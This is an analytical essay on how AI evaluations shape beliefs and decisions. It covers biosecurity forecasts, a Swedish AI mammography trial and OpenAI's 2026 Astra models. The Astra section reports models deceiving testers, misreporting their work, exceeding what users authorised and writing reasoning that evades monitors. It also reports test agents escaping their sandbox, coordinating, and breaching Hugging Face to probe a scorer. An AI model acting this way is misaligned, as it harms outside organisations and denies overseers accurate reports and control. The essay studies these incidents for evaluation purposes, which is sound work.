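In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) measured the effect of such evaluations at Level 3. For its 2025 survey, FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the probability that human action would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

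The median expert put this at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the VCT. That change is 0.70 on the log-likelihood measure from the urogram study. Most participants expected no model to match such a team before 2030, but FRI and SecureBio then found that o3 already had.

The experts' answers were not entirely consistent. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, slightly below the figure for success on a written test. One would expect a higher estimate, because making the virus is much closer to an attack than answering virology questions is. The difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

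Respondents were also considering a hypothetical result, and people may misjudge how much a real one would change their estimates. A later FRI survey gives some reason to suspect this. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median estimate of the risk in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, and some respondents may not have known about o3.

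The later survey recorded beliefs before and after a real result, from the laboratory trial. Beforehand, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists expected 30% and 40%, which were further from the actual results than the superforecasters' 8% and 16%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a belief change of −0.18. The trial may not have caused the whole change, because the forecasters had also seen each other's estimates and no comparison group answered twice without seeing the result. Events in 2028 won't show which estimate was better either, because a year without an epidemic is almost equally likely under both.

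The forecasters said their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. But they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

### From laboratory skill to deaths

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to complete the chain using historical cases, expert judgement and forecasts. Suppose AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and a study of the other steps in an attack also gives significant results. The annual probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year and stresses that all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

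The laboratory trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 fell short of this scenario. The 95% interval for the difference in core completion runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The participants also produced a virus simpler than influenza. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take longer.

A simple formula shows which unknowns matter most:

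extra deaths per year = A × s × (u − 1) × (1 − g) × D

A is the number of serious attempts per year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, and u is the uplift from AI for a whole attempt. Safeguards block a share g of that uplift. D is the number of deaths from a successful attack.

In an invented example, there is one attempt a year, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI, and a successful attack kills a million people. If u is 1.42 and there are no safeguards, AI adds 420 expected deaths a year. Raising u to 2.62, the top of the trial's interval for a single task, increases that to 1,620. But if A and s could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimate of 420 could be anywhere from about 4 to 42,000.

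The link from practical skill to a successful attack is therefore the weakest. The trial gave its participants a laboratory and materials, and they did not have to work in secret. Some real attackers would lack these advantages, while others might have years of training or a team. For hepatitis C, researchers could check whether patients in the treatment studies resembled people found by screening. For weapons risk, they cannot observe enough attackers to make a similar comparison, and a direct experiment would be unethical, so they have to rely on judgement.

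Evidence on safeguards is also thin. In FRI's 2025 survey, the median expert thought that protecting AI models against misuse and legally requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders would together reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That would remove about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. The estimate does not separate the effects of the two measures.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Few of these participants used Claude Opus 4, the only Anthropic model at the time with the company's stronger filters. Anthropic's own testers found a few ways past those filters, which the company says it could fix. Such tests measure how hard the filters are to evade, but not how many attackers would give up or turn to other sources.

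### Decisions on an incomplete chain

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, including better protection against theft of the model and filters that check questions and answers about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the safeguards a precaution, because the company had not determined that the model needed them but could not rule it out.

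The uplift trial was part of the evidence, but it may not have changed the decision. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had already decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protection, even if it had not yet established the need. The trial might have mattered more for Sonnet 4, which kept the older safeguards after scoring lower. Establishing an effect at Level 4 would require knowing what Anthropic would have done with each model if the scores had been different.

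OpenAI similarly gave its ChatGPT agent a precautionary "High" rating for biological and chemical risk in July 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

By 2026 Anthropic used two thresholds. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones, which would require a model to perform like a world-leading expert or research team. *CB Threat Models*, another summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Mythos Preview did not cross CB-2. The model tended to propose over-complicated experiments and could not reliably tell workable plans from unworkable ones. In a trial of catastrophic scenarios, no participant produced a plan that graders considered both credible and greatly improved by the model's help.

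In June, Anthropic (2026) released a new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because it was so capable. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models the company released in September.

The case for acting on such evidence rests on the size of the possible harm. Even a 5% chance that a model created GovAI's scenario would mean about 500 expected deaths a year. Safeguards also take months to develop, so METR argues that companies should build them before a trial shows an urgent need. Epoch AI finds no strong evidence in existing evaluations that AI enables amateurs to develop biological weapons, but considers Anthropic's precaution largely justified because the risk is plausible.

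Critics can reply that the measured effect shrank as the tests became more realistic, from about fourfold on a screen to perhaps 1.4-fold in a laboratory, and that most experts had expected a larger effect. A small probability multiplied by a very large harm can justify restricting almost any technology. Filters also sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions, which will do more harm as AI becomes more useful to biologists. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the new safeguards if they proved unnecessary, but a developer that says this should also specify what result would be enough to remove them.

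The case for acting is stronger for narrow filters than for withholding a model, because a developer can adjust filters as evidence arrives. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, not counting preparation, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still predict practical help. This schedule works only if a developer can strengthen safeguards after release. If the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, users can remove the safeguards, and a later trial that finds a large uplift will come too late.

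## AI in breast screening and the case against a fixed order of levels

Researchers can follow women after a mammogram, but they cannot follow would-be attackers to see whether an AI model helped them. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Its researchers measured accuracy, decisions and later cancers, but not what radiologists believed (Level 3), so the trial also bears on whether researchers must study the levels in order.

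### How the trial worked

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative that MASAI tried at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. After a radiographer took the mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the image as usual. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave the image a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7.2% of images that scored 10, and one read the rest.

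The AI also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading, and they always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests. They were also told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of the women in that top 1%.

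The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women did not. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. Only 0.2% of the women who came for screening declined to take part, so the participants were almost exactly the women the programme serves.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

The table combines these results with the trial's main outcome, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts of interval cancers were calculated from their published rates.

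| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false positives. The gain was smaller among the first 80,033 women, for whom *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Subtracting those women from the total implies that AI-supported reading found about 60% more cancers among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists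 may have learned to use and trust the system. Chance could also explain the change, because the later period includes only about 150 cancers.

Finding more cancers helps women only if those cancers would have harmed them. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that can only do harm. MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. A fall in this rate would be better evidence of benefit than a rise in the number of cancers found.

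The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers showed, as they had intended, that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, because the upper end of the confidence interval is below 1.20. They did not show that it reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also notes that the fall was not significant, but takes the extra cancers found at screening as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

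That reading may be too strong. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the AI group afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in fifty trials. The extra 65 are presumably a mixture of cancers that the control group's next screening will find and cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

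Both kinds raise the AI group's measured sensitivity, because they count as detected in that group but not as missed in the other. If the AI group would also have had 355 diagnosed cancers without AI, screening caught all but 82 of them, for a sensitivity of 77%. This is about halfway between the two published figures.

The types of cancer give mixed evidence. Only 23 of the 76 extra cancers were in situ (had not invaded the surrounding tissue), and none of those 23 was of the lowest grade, which doctors are most likely to overdiagnose. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 versus 48), although the published abstract presents this comparison as descriptive. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive.

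No one yet knows whether AI-supported reading saves lives. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 women die of breast cancer during a trial and that AI prevents one in twenty of these deaths. Researchers would need about three million women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In November, England began a three-year trial with nearly 700,000 women and the stated aim of detecting cancer earlier, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

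### Why the AI's own accuracy was not enough

Before MASAI, researchers had mostly tested such systems on old images. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the screening mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers. Two radiologists judged whether each cancer had been visible and whether the AI had located it. A study like this can show how many cancers the AI might have helped to find, but the AI's scores did not affect the women's care.

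AI's potential to reduce interval cancers can look much larger than its actual effect. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, another study of past mammograms, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers. In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was only 12% lower with AI. The two studies covered different women, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. The AI in MASAI gave its top score to 7.2% of women, while radiologists recalled only 2.1%. They therefore did not recall most of the women with top scores, some of whom may have had cancer. Removing the second reader for the other images may also have let some cancers through.

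The way radiologists use the AI also matters. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist reading with AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading without it. In the Swedish study, the AI's score could send an image to a meeting of two radiologists. MASAI's radiologists saw the score as they read, which the researchers hoped would make them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and slower to recall women with low-risk ones. The studies also used different software, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause of the different results. But nobody could have predicted such differences from the AI's accuracy alone, which Hernström and colleagues give as a reason for randomised trials.

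### Levels as kinds of evidence

Lijmer and colleagues had argued in 2009 that researchers need not work through the levels in order. They found 31 papers that proposed or reused a scheme for evaluating tests in stages. The papers contained 19 different schemes, published between 1978 and 2007, each with four to seven elements. Several writers had turned the radiologists' levels into phases like those of drug development. Freedman, for example, likened accuracy studies to Phase II drug trials, and studies of changes in patients' management to Phase III trials.

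There is a good case for evaluating tests in a set order. If a cheap early study shows that a test is useless, researchers can avoid the cost of a large trial and spare volunteers the risk. Doctors have also adopted tests too early, and Lijmer and colleagues give the dexamethasone suppression test for depression as an example. They accept that a phased approach, such as Sackett and Haynes's, makes sense for the early study of a new marker.

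They do not accept it for the whole hierarchy. In their view, accuracy studies are "neither sufficient nor always necessary" to show that a test improves patients' health. Sometimes there is no reference standard, or the new test is better than the standard, so some of its correct results count as errors. If the standard detects 80 of 100 ill people and the new test detects those 80 and 15 more, an accuracy study will record the 15 as false positives, while a trial could show whether treating them helps. Other tests predict the course of an illness or guide the choice of drug, and what counts as a correct result may be unclear.

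Hunink and Krestin, whose argument Lijmer and colleagues summarise, wanted to replace the linear approach with a circular one, in which people develop, assess and use a technology at the same time. They regarded the linear approach as a product of the industrial age, and thought that accuracy studies of fast-changing technology often finish too late to influence decisions. MASAI illustrates the problem because a newer version of its software gives the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. In a circular approach, a screening programme might check the new version on stored images, start using it and keep counting interval cancers.

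The risk is that use spreads faster than assessment, as it did with CT scanners. A circular approach therefore needs someone with the power to withdraw a technology when the results are bad.

This critique applies more to Fryback and Thornbury's readers than to the two themselves. Lijmer and colleagues acknowledge that neither Fryback and Thornbury nor the College's committee proposed phases, although people have often interpreted the hierarchy that way. Fryback and Thornbury's claim that each lower level is logically necessary is about the test itself, not about which studies must come first.

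The claim that a test can benefit patients only by being accurate gives researchers a reason to skip levels, because a trial that finds a benefit would also show that the test is accurate enough. Failure at a lower level would be the only reason to stop, and only where the claim holds. It does not always hold if "accurate" means more accurate than existing practice. If MASAI had found the same number of cancers in both groups, the AI would still have avoided 44% of the readings, but a rule that required higher accuracy first would have rejected it.

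Researchers may be able to run a trial without a reference standard. In a randomised trial of monitoring AI agents for hidden goals, for example, they could compare the damage in the two groups even if they could not tell which of the monitor's alarms were correct.

### The test-treatment pathway

The exceptions to the necessity claim are easier to understand in terms of the test-treatment pathway, which is everything that happens between the decision to order a test and the patient's final health. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues (2012) built their framework for trials around this pathway in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*. A test can affect health at several points along it.

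| Route | Medical example | Could it differ between MASAI's groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of the test | Pneumoencephalography occasionally killed the patient | No, all the women had the same kind of mammogram |
| Timing | A rapid blood test lets doctors treat heart failure sooner | Yes, through earlier detection |
| Decisions | A CT scan leads a surgeon to cancel an operation | Yes, in whom radiologists recalled |
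| Treatment | Newer hepatitis C drugs cure more of the people whom screening finds | Yes, if smaller tumours need milder treatment |
| People's responses | A negative result relieves a patient's anxiety | Yes, if radiologists trusted the AI too much or too little |

A test's accuracy matters mainly because it affects decisions and treatment, so a more accurate test can still leave patients worse off if its result arrives too late. A test can also help patients in one way and harm them in another. For example, a more sensitive reading of mammograms might find one woman's cancer early but give another woman a false alarm that discourages her from coming back. An AI evaluation can also cause harm directly if the model being tested reaches real computer systems.

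### Why trials of tests need so many people

A trial that follows the whole pathway captures all of these effects, but it is expensive because most people would receive the same care whichever test they had. In MASAI, radiologists recalled 2.1% of women in one group and 1.9% in the other. The two ways of reading could therefore have led to different recall decisions for at most about 4% of women. The rest add to the size of the trial but provide almost no information about which way of reading is better for women's health.

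Suppose that two tests disagree in a share d of people, and that following the new test instead of the old one improves the average outcome of those people by Δ. Everyone else receives the same treatment either way. If researchers randomise everyone to one test or the other, the average difference between the groups is:

difference = d × Δ + (1 − d) × 0 = d × Δ

The number of people a trial needs is proportional to the variance of the outcome divided by the square of the difference. Researchers could instead give everyone both tests and randomise only the people whose results disagree, so that one test or the other guides their treatment. The difference is then Δ, and if the variance is the same in both trials:

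people randomised in the first design / people randomised in the second = Δ² / (d × Δ)² = 1 / d²

When the tests disagree in 5% of people, this is 1 / 0.05², or 400. However, researchers using the second design must test 1 / 0.05 = 20 people to find one whose results disagree.

In an invented example, 20% of the people with conflicting results have a bad outcome if doctors follow the old test, and 10% if they follow the new one. The table gives the approximate sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

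| | Randomise everyone | Randomise only people with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in bad outcomes | 0.5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| People randomised | 160,000 | 400 |
| People tested | 160,000 | 8,000 |
| Tests performed | 160,000 | 16,000 |

The figure of 400 is based on the assumption of equal variance, which holds in this example if about 15% of the people with matching results also have a bad outcome. If only 1% do, outcomes vary much less across the whole group, and a trial of everyone needs about 21,000 people, roughly 50 times as many as the smaller design.

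The calculation also assumes that the tests affect health only through the choice of treatment. If one test is painful, slow or frightening, it also affects people whose results agree, and a trial that randomises only people with conflicting results will not measure that effect. Researchers must be able to perform both tests on the same person without one affecting the other, and doctors must do what the assigned test indicates. If doctors comply for only 80% of the people with conflicting results and treat the rest the same way whichever test was assigned, the difference shrinks by a fifth and either design needs 56% more people. Lijmer and colleagues warn that doctors may find a trial's protocol hard to follow, and that a trial of a test always evaluates the treatment that follows it too.

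These conditions explain why the smaller design would have suited MASAI badly. The researchers would have had to have every image read both ways, so the trial would not have saved the radiologists any work. They would also have had to randomly assign some women with suspicious mammograms to no recall, which few doctors or patients would accept. The design is easier to defend when nobody knows which treatment is better for people with conflicting results, as with the small blood clots that only the newer lung scan can show.

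### What a result reveals and what acting on it achieves

In *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026), Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan proposed measuring a test's explanatory and pragmatic effectiveness separately. A test has explanatory effectiveness if its result shows who benefits more from a treatment, beyond what doctors already know about the patient. It has pragmatic effectiveness if using the result to choose treatments improves the average outcome.

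A test can have the first without the second. Suppose that a drug adds ten months of life for people who test positive and two months for people who test negative. The result reveals a large difference, but everyone should take the drug, so the test changes nothing. The formula for pragmatic effectiveness makes this explicit:

average gain = share of people whose treatment changes × average gain among those people

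This has the same form as d × Δ, except that d now counts changed treatments instead of conflicting results. Conflicting results can still lead to the same treatment, so d may be even smaller than the rate of disagreement between tests.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the distinction with artificial data on 603 patients, modelled on a trial of the drug panitumumab for advanced colorectal cancer. The test looks for mutations in the KRAS gene. In an analysis that already accounted for the patients' age, region and general fitness, adding the KRAS result typically shifted the predicted benefit of the drug by about 120 days. Yet the best treatment rule that used the result gained only 8 days of survival on average over the best rule without it, with a 95% interval from 5 days lost to 21 gained. The result changed the recommended treatment for about 21% of patients, and the estimated gain among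 them averaged around 39 days.

Researchers can estimate both quantities from existing records, without a new trial, but only if they have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The cohort studies of hepatitis C had the same weakness. The main calculation also compares the best possible treatment rules, so it shows what a test could achieve if doctors neither misread nor ignored it.

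Zhang and colleagues point out that an AI device can improve care by adding information, by improving the rule for acting on information, or both. MASAI did both. The scores and marks gave radiologists new information, and the triage rule removed the second reader for more than nine in ten images. The rule reduced the radiologists' work, and the information probably helped them find more cancers, because removing a reader should not by itself increase detection. A third group, in which two radiologists read every image with the AI's help, would have separated these effects. If that group had fewer interval cancers than the triage group, screening programmes would know how many missed cancers they were accepting to save radiologists' time.

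## OpenAI's Astra models: changed decisions and harm done by testing

The Swedish breast screening trial had a control group that showed what radiologists did without AI. When a developer changes its plans after an AI evaluation, there is no such comparison, so outsiders have to judge from the developer's statements and their timing whether the result led to the change. OpenAI changed its plans several times in 2026 after testing its Astra models, and these changes are good cases for examining whether AI evaluations reach Level 4. Some evaluations that year also caused harm, because models being tested broke into the computers of real organisations.

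### August: a level OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework and applies stronger safeguards at higher grades. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had graded earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, the level below Critical.

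OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that, based on recent internal tests and experts' assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of cyber concerns.

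OpenAI announced the pause the day after reaching its conclusion, which suggests that the result caused the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reports that the finding prompted the pause, but Axios got this from OpenAI, so its report is not independent confirmation.

Another possible cause was a break-in that OpenAI had discovered less than three weeks earlier. Its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the Astra result as reasons for a wider slowdown. This included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) for the latest models intended for release. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the pause to the break-in alone,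 so it is unclear whether the Astra result contributed to it.

OpenAI's monitoring rules allow a better comparison. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in training or evaluation. After the Astra result, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, but not to every use of Sol. The break-in could explain the first rule, which covers both models, but the test result better explains the extra rule, which covers only Astra. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, so the extra rule was a real change.

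OpenAI may also have had commercial motives. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings. A company in that position might slow down to look responsible, but it also has a strong reason not to delay its best product.

### September: a restricted release and a cancelled one

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that these flaws had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

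Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Astra ran code of its choice in 31.5% of attempts on what appears to be the same test. The drop from 100% is consistent with OpenAI's worry, although the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit and the two scores may not count the same thing.

In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and in an operating system, and combined them into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on independent tests by the security firm Irregular, says the model also successfully attacked a common browser. But the testers had switched off one of the browser's protections, so the attack would not by itself have taken over an ordinary computer. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" systems, which a few successful attacks cannot prove, so the grade was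 partly a judgement.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The link between result and decision is stronger than in August, because OpenAI restricted the functions that its tests had shown to be dangerous and released the rest. A general wish to appear cautious would not explain that choice as well. But OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards at every launch since February, so it would probably have imposed some limits on Astra whatever the tests showed. The effect of the result is the difference between the limits OpenAI would have imposed anyway and those it did impose, and only OpenAI could say how large that difference was.

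At the end of the month OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking them. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

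This is the best evidence of an effect at Level 4, because the decision can be compared with an earlier plan and a named official gave the test results as the reason for the change. However, the press accounts describe the results only in words, without rates or a pass mark. OpenAI had also just paused the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models after a separate incident on 20 September, and that pause might have delayed the release anyway. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the incident involved a different model. Infobae lists prices for a lighter model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI evidently sold that model and did not hold back the whole generation.

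### November: a similar fault, a different decision

By 18 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. It succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on recent flaws in V8 and Chrome, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions and acknowledged that the new model was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Tighter restrictions in response to a higher score are what one would expect if cyber results influence OpenAI's decisions.

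The alignment results are harder to reconcile with the decision. GPT-6.2 Astra leaves out obstacles more often when it reports on its work, and in early tests it resisted attempts to get around its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the model refuses and said it was still investigating the omissions. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but without rates for both models and a fixed pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had relaxed its standard.

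### Tests that disagree about the same model

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model at release, but testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack in a simulation, tampering with software that other programs depend on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were out of bounds. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were switched off for the test. The rates in the table's last row come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's rate for exceeding the authorised target comes from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, and the other two rows come from OpenAI.

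| What the test measured | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Tried to break into decoy systems instead of solving the task | OpenAI | 56% | 0% |
| Refused disguised requests for forbidden cyber help | OpenAI | 59% | 91.5% |
| Completed an unrequested attack on out-of-bounds targets | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI's result does not prove that Astra is more willing than Sol to break rules, because Astra may just be better at completing the attack. Suppose both models try the attack in 35% of runs, and Sol succeeds in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83%. Sol would then complete the attack in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 29%, close to what AISI found. For the people who might be attacked, however, completed attacks matter more than the model's willingness.

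OpenAI's testers saw no violations by Astra, while AISI's saw many. The tests used different tasks and conditions, and differences in ability cannot explain the gap. OpenAI had modelled its decoy test on the Hugging Face break-in and had focused on teaching Astra to respect restrictions during training. The absence of violations in OpenAI's tests is good evidence that it corrected a particular fault, but weaker evidence about how Astra behaves in unfamiliar situations. Socket objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card describes them.

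OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the flags depended on that reasoning, Astra may have fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. For example, if Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80, then 40 flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and was caught at the same rate, or 100 times and was caught at half the rate. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors.

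### When the test itself does harm

Some medical tests injure the patients who take them, but the Hugging Face break-in harmed an organisation that had no part in the test. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that protect its customers so that it could measure its models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another.

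METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords or similar credentials and some internal data. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models and data it hosts for the public.

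METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

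Faulty test questions helped cause the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks accounted for 93% of those that the agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

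(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

Many agents had already worked out the hidden text by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Impossible tasks are a defect at Level 1, the technical quality of the test. In most tests such a defect only makes the score less reliable, but here it gave capable agents a reason to look for a way out.

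Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar accidents, in which their models broke into real systems during testing. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

AISI, an independent evaluator, also had an incident. OpenAI describes a test in which AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated network to attack and live internet access to download tools. Sol took two actions outside the simulation. AISI had told Sol which networks it could attack but not how it could use the internet, and considers that omission a possible cause. A news report posted by the office of US Rep. Ted Lieu says that in another incident, Anthropic's Mythos model created fake identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project.

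### What evaluators changed afterwards

Switching off safeguards shows evaluators what a model can do but makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI later reran ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. A test under those conditions would be much safer, but it could miss what the model would do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards.

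OpenAI therefore kept testing its models' full capability and tried to contain the tests better. It isolated test computers more strictly from the internet and from each other, monitored agents' reasoning, and began rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers who run dangerous evaluations.

Its procedures for acting on warnings had failed too. In late May, one team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. The observation failed at Level 3 because it did not change the beliefs of the people who could have stopped the tests. Under the new rules, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that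 the alert is false.

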